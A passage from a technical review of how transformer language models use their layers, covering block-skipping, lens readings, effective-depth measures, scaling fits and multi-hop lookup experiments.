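where F′_ℓ is what block ℓ writes after the skip. The researchers took the largest change over all positions and prompts, in case a block matters only occasionally. Skipping a block in the second half had little effect on what later blocks wrote, but it changed the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier block did. The late blocks seem to make important contributions that depend little on each other. Part of this independence may come from the growth of the stream, which makes later blocks less sensitive to changes in their input.

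In another version, they skipped a block only at earlier token positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping blocks in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. The effect must decline somewhat with depth, because only the blocks after ℓ can pass on what block ℓ wrote at an earlier position, and none follow the last block. But the effect collapsed with half the network still remaining, which is good evidence that the second half computes little that later positions reuse.

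*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that, as in language models, skipping later blocks in protein models had little effect on the remaining computation, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. Models that don't generate proteins from left to right had a second region of weak influence among the early blocks.

#### Harder problems and deeper models

To test whether difficult problems use more depth, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score,

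d = Σ ℓ e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ,

where e_ℓ is the effect of skipping block ℓ on later positions. A higher score means that later blocks matter more. The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across the number of facts that questions in the MQuAKE dataset require a model to combine. Each level had 20 examples.

They also replaced one token's hidden state with an average state at various depths, to find how deep into the network the model kept using that token. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens, including those for later steps of the calculation, mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model had worked through the steps in order, the later numbers should have mattered deeper into the network than the earlier ones. The result was less clear for a two-step factual question.

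Finally, they fitted linear maps from every layer of the 28-block Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 48-block Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the midpoint of the small model best predicted the midpoint of the large one. If the larger model had repeated the smaller one's work and then done something new, the small model should have matched only the larger model's first 28 blocks. The result supports the view that the larger model stretches the same computation over more blocks. It is weaker evidence that the larger model computes nothing new, because any new computation could be in the part of each state that the maps failed to predict.

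### Three definitions of effective depth

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses some of these measurements to define effective depth in three ways. It is the point where the block outputs switch from opposing the residual stream to aligning with it, where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, or where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3. The table gives effective depth as a fraction of all blocks, for base models on GSM8K.

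| Model | Blocks | Alignment | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth is a roughly constant fraction of total depth across model sizes, and that models therefore leave much of their depth unused. But the amount unused depends on how effective depth is defined. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it is 47 blocks by the first definition and 60 by the third, and the third leaves almost no blocks unused. The two smallest models have the same number of blocks, so the comparison covers only three depths.

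Training models to write long chains of reasoning did not increase these fractions. They were also similar across HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME, a harder mathematics competition. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, for example, the KL definition gave 0.75 on HellaSwag, 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.89 on AIME.

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) applied the overlap definition to questions about tables. Most models stabilised at 75% to 90% of their depth, and fine-tuning on tables barely changed this. The paper interprets this as confirmation that tables require deep processing. But Hu and colleagues got fractions of 0.86 to 0.97 with the same definition on HellaSwag's common-sense questions, so late stabilisation doesn't show that tables are especially demanding.

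#### A measure that is low by construction

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, instead count how many distinct states a model passes through. They compare states with CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotations and overall size. If ρ_k is the average similarity between states k blocks apart, then

D = L / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ_k],

with k running from 1 to L − 1. D equals L if all the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same.

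For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 blocks, D was between 1.15 and 2.30. It would be easy to conclude that these models waste nearly all their blocks, but Gahtan and colleagues show that this is wrong. Suppose every block writes something completely new, unrelated to all the other outputs and equally large. The state at depth 30 still makes up most of the state at depth 32. In general, the similarity between depths ℓ and m is ℓ/m when ℓ is smaller, and putting this into the formula gives

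D = 2L/(L + 1),

which is always below 2. A 32-block model of this kind would score 1.94.

Fifteen of the 16 models measured scored 20% to 44% below this reference value. Correlations between the updates largely explained the gap, but differences in the size of the updates did not. The gap is not evidence of unused depth. All three blocks of the toy network are essential, yet its D of 1.17 is 22% below its reference value of 1.5, because block 3 copies a value already in the stream.

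### Averaging or composition

Liu and colleagues approach the question through the loss. They fitted results from about 200 models in the 2022 Chinchilla study with

C = C_0 + a/m^0.98 + b/L^1.2 + c/T^0.30,

where m is the model's width and T the number of training tokens. The exponent of 1.2 for depth has an uncertainty of 0.3, so it is consistent with 1. With an exponent of exactly 1, doubling the number of blocks would halve the part of the loss that comes from limited depth.

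Averaging would make the loss fall as 1/L, an exponent of 1. If each of the L blocks contributes an independent error of about 1/L, the total error is typically √L × 1/L, or 1/√L. Near the best output, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/L. If the blocks instead followed a smooth path in small steps, the theory predicts that the loss would typically fall as 1/L³ once training had converged.

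Small residual networks trained to imitate a 128-block network mostly behaved as predicted. The exponent was about 1 when the imitated network had unrelated blocks. With identical blocks, which produce a smooth path, the exponent reached 3 with enough training but stayed close to 1 when training was incomplete. This happened most easily when the target probabilities were concentrated on a few answers. Language models often have to learn such probabilities too, so an exponent near 1 doesn't rule out a smooth path.

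The hidden states give further evidence against a smooth path. In Pythia models, neighbouring blocks' updates were nearly at right angles, whereas on a smooth path they would point in similar directions. The middle blocks of Pythia-410M turned 99.6% of token states by similar small angles, and each block in deeper models turned them by less. This differs from what Liu and colleagues had expected under composition, where simple inputs would settle early.

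But evenly sized updates at right angles are also compatible with composition. In the toy network, each block writes in dimensions that the others leave alone, so all three updates are at right angles to each other. Block 2 turns the state by 35° and block 3 by 30°. The blocks do no averaging, and each depends on the output of the one before it. The averaging account fits the loss and the geometry well, but these measurements don't show whether one block uses another's output. Liu and colleagues say they can't exclude other mechanisms.

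Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure this dependence directly. For block i and a later block j, they calculate

U = F_j(h + F_i(h)) − F_j(h),

the change in what block j writes when block i has run first. U is zero if the blocks work independently. For larger groups, they subtract everything that smaller subsets of the blocks can explain. They then divide the length of the result by the length of the last block's actual output. In the toy network, this ratio averages 1 for all three blocks together, so the measure correctly detects that they work jointly.

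In seven Pythia, OLMo and Amber models, the ratio for pairs of neighbouring blocks rose during training from 0.30–0.43 to 0.52–0.80. For groups of six neighbouring blocks, it rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40. Subtracting the joint component from the stream always raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. For groups of three blocks in Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the joint component raised perplexity 809-fold, while subtracting the random vector raised it twofold.

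These results are hard to reconcile with fully independent refinements. The damage figures are weaker evidence than they look, because later blocks may ignore most random directions. A better control would subtract a piece of equal length from the last block's ordinary output. Kim and Lim also tested only neighbouring blocks in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In Pythia-410M, the interactions became concentrated in the earlier interior blocks, so their findings may be compatible with weak dependence among Llama's late blocks.

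### Early guesses of frequent words

Gupta and colleagues call their version of refinement "Guess-then-Refine". On this view, the very common tokens that the tuned lens shows in early layers are the model's first guesses, and later layers replace most of them. When a rare token ranks first after block 1, later layers almost always replace it.

A reader that received no input, and so could learn only how common each token is, would produce much the same pattern. If "the" made up half of a model's final predictions, this reader would rank it first at every position and be wrong half the time. In a real vocabulary, even the most common token makes up only a small share of predictions, so far more of the reader's choices would need revision.

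Gupta and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that corpus frequencies are the best guide when a model has gathered little context. They suggest that the model learns this strategy during pretraining. But pretraining rewards only the final output, whereas the tuned lens is trained to make the best possible prediction at every depth, so the lens may be producing the guess rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues ran ablations on the lens and concluded that its readings reflect the information in early layers. That can be true even if the model never uses the guess, so a high revision rate doesn't show that later blocks are correcting anything. One could test this by removing the directions that favour common tokens from an early state and checking whether the later blocks respond.

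Their evidence that depth use varies with the task is stronger in some cases than in others. On multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers rose to the top of Pythia-6.9B's lens readings, usually in the first half of the network, before the model chose among them. To check this, the researchers copied the state at the answer position from a sentiment question into a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. The switch came at about the depth the lens had indicated. The patching result is causal evidence that the model settles the type of answer partway through.

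In answers of several tokens, the first token became readable later than the rest. This fits the idea that easier predictions need fewer blocks, since "York" is easy to predict after "New". Function words such as "the" also reached the top ranks earlier than nouns and verbs. Frequency alone could explain this, because function words would rank highly even in a guess made without any information about the context. Comparing function words with nouns and verbs of equal frequency would test whether it does.

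### Metrics and kinds of task

Whether late blocks appear useful can depend on the metric. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed blocks from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, only the earliest blocks mattered much. When the models had to generate an answer, removing middle or late blocks also caused large drops.

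Comparing probabilities requires only that the right option score above the other options, even if the model gives some other text a higher probability. Generation requires the right token to score above every other token in the vocabulary, often many times in a row. Small damage at each step can therefore cause large losses on written answers. For example, if removing a block adds a 0.5% chance of a fatal error at each token, a 200-token solution has only about a 37% chance of avoiding such an error.

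The effect of removing a block also varied with the task. Looking up a value stored in the prompt depended almost entirely on Llama's first few blocks, where removing one could lower accuracy by 0.8. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B lost more than 0.5 when some single blocks were removed, including block 35, at the end of the network. Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval relies on shallow blocks and reasoning on middle and deep ones. But the lookup task compared probabilities while GSM8K required long written solutions, so the task and the metric changed together. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model, since Llama-3.1-8B with written reasoning was most sensitive to the loss of shallow and middle blocks. Testing long answers that require no reasoning, such as copying a passage, would help isolate the effect of the task.

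*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with one-token answers. Each story describes a chain of 2 to 10 family relationships, and the model has to name the resulting relationship. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter.

In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, logit-lens accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference. In patching experiments, information about a relationship generally started moving to later positions earlier in the network when the chain was longer. These models seem to handle longer chains partly by starting sooner. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues could miss this change because it rises only when later blocks become more important.

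Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues found no effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. The evidence for pretrained models is still limited. Phi-4-Reasoning's intermediate layers had the right answer on up to half of the ten-step stories, but its final accuracy was only 10%, often because the last layers replaced the right answer with a blank line to fill in.

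### Tasks with a known number of steps

Methods for measuring depth are easier to judge on tasks where the required number of blocks is known. Many lookup tasks with k steps can be solved with fewer than k blocks. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a chain of lookups. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the last token is "a". The previous "a" was followed by "b", so one hop gives "b". The most recent "b" before that one was followed by "c", so two hops give "c".

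A transformer can do k such hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. Once every position has found where one hop leads, it can look up the result stored at that destination, which gives two hops. Repeating this gives four, then eight. Small models learned to do the same. Those with four, five and six layers handled up to 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively, and their attention patterns resembled the theoretical solution. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows a related result for searching a graph, where each layer beyond the second doubles how far ahead the model can check before each move.

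This weakens the evidence from the flat depth score, because going from two hops to four requires only one extra layer in this construction. Even if the model composed its answers perfectly, a shift of one block in 80 would be very hard to detect with 20 examples per level. It would also be hard to see in Hu and colleagues' fractions.

The order in which a model computes its intermediate results is a more sensitive test. *Turbo Connection* (2026) cites work by Biran and colleagues (2024) showing that language models handle the first hop of two-step questions in lower layers and the second in higher ones. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at shallower depths than swapping the answer. These results contradict the claim that models don't compose at all, but they don't show that models use most of their depth to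 do it.

#### Finding the blocks that do the work

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) traces how trained networks follow chains of lookups, such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". A chain of D lookups needs at least log₃(2D) layers. Muşat trained three 12-layer models, each with one attention head per layer, on chains of three lookups. Each model relied on only four of its 12 heads, and three would have been enough.

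A 24-layer model trained on four lookups came closest to performing one step per block. Heads in layers 14 and 21 found the first result, and heads in layers 22, 23 and 24 found the next three, one per layer. Muşat identified this circuit from the attention patterns and checked it with ablations. Removing everything outside it raised the model's average squared error only from 0.031 to 0.045. A lens or output head at the final position would find the answer only after the last layer, which would suggest that the model uses its full depth, although the circuit has heads in just five layers.

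Having enough layers doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use them. Muşat's models, whatever their depth, failed even on three lookups unless training also rewarded the intermediate results. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that on logic problems of known depth, models with 16 and 32 layers did no better than one with 8 unless training included an additional corrective objective. With too few layers, accuracy can drop sharply. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer model solved three-step problems perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 46.1% with four steps and 25.1% with five.

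Csordás and colleagues also ran their token-replacement test on 244-million-parameter models they had trained from scratch on mathematics. In these models, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers, especially in models that apply the same layers repeatedly. The test can therefore detect deeper processing, so the negative result in Llama is more informative, although they examined only four examples. Fine-tuning a Llama model on mathematics did not produce the same pattern in most examples.

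In Curth and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, the depth at which answers became readable depended on how much of the model the fine-tuning could change. When they trained all the weights on family stories, the models lost their general language ability, and answers became readable at later layers for longer chains of family relationships. When they adjusted only the attention parts with LoRA, the models kept their language ability, and answers became readable at similar depths for every chain length. Patching still showed that these models used more layers to combine information for longer chains. They also kept their accuracy on chains of 11 to 15 relationships, longer than any in training, while the fully fine-tuned models got worse.
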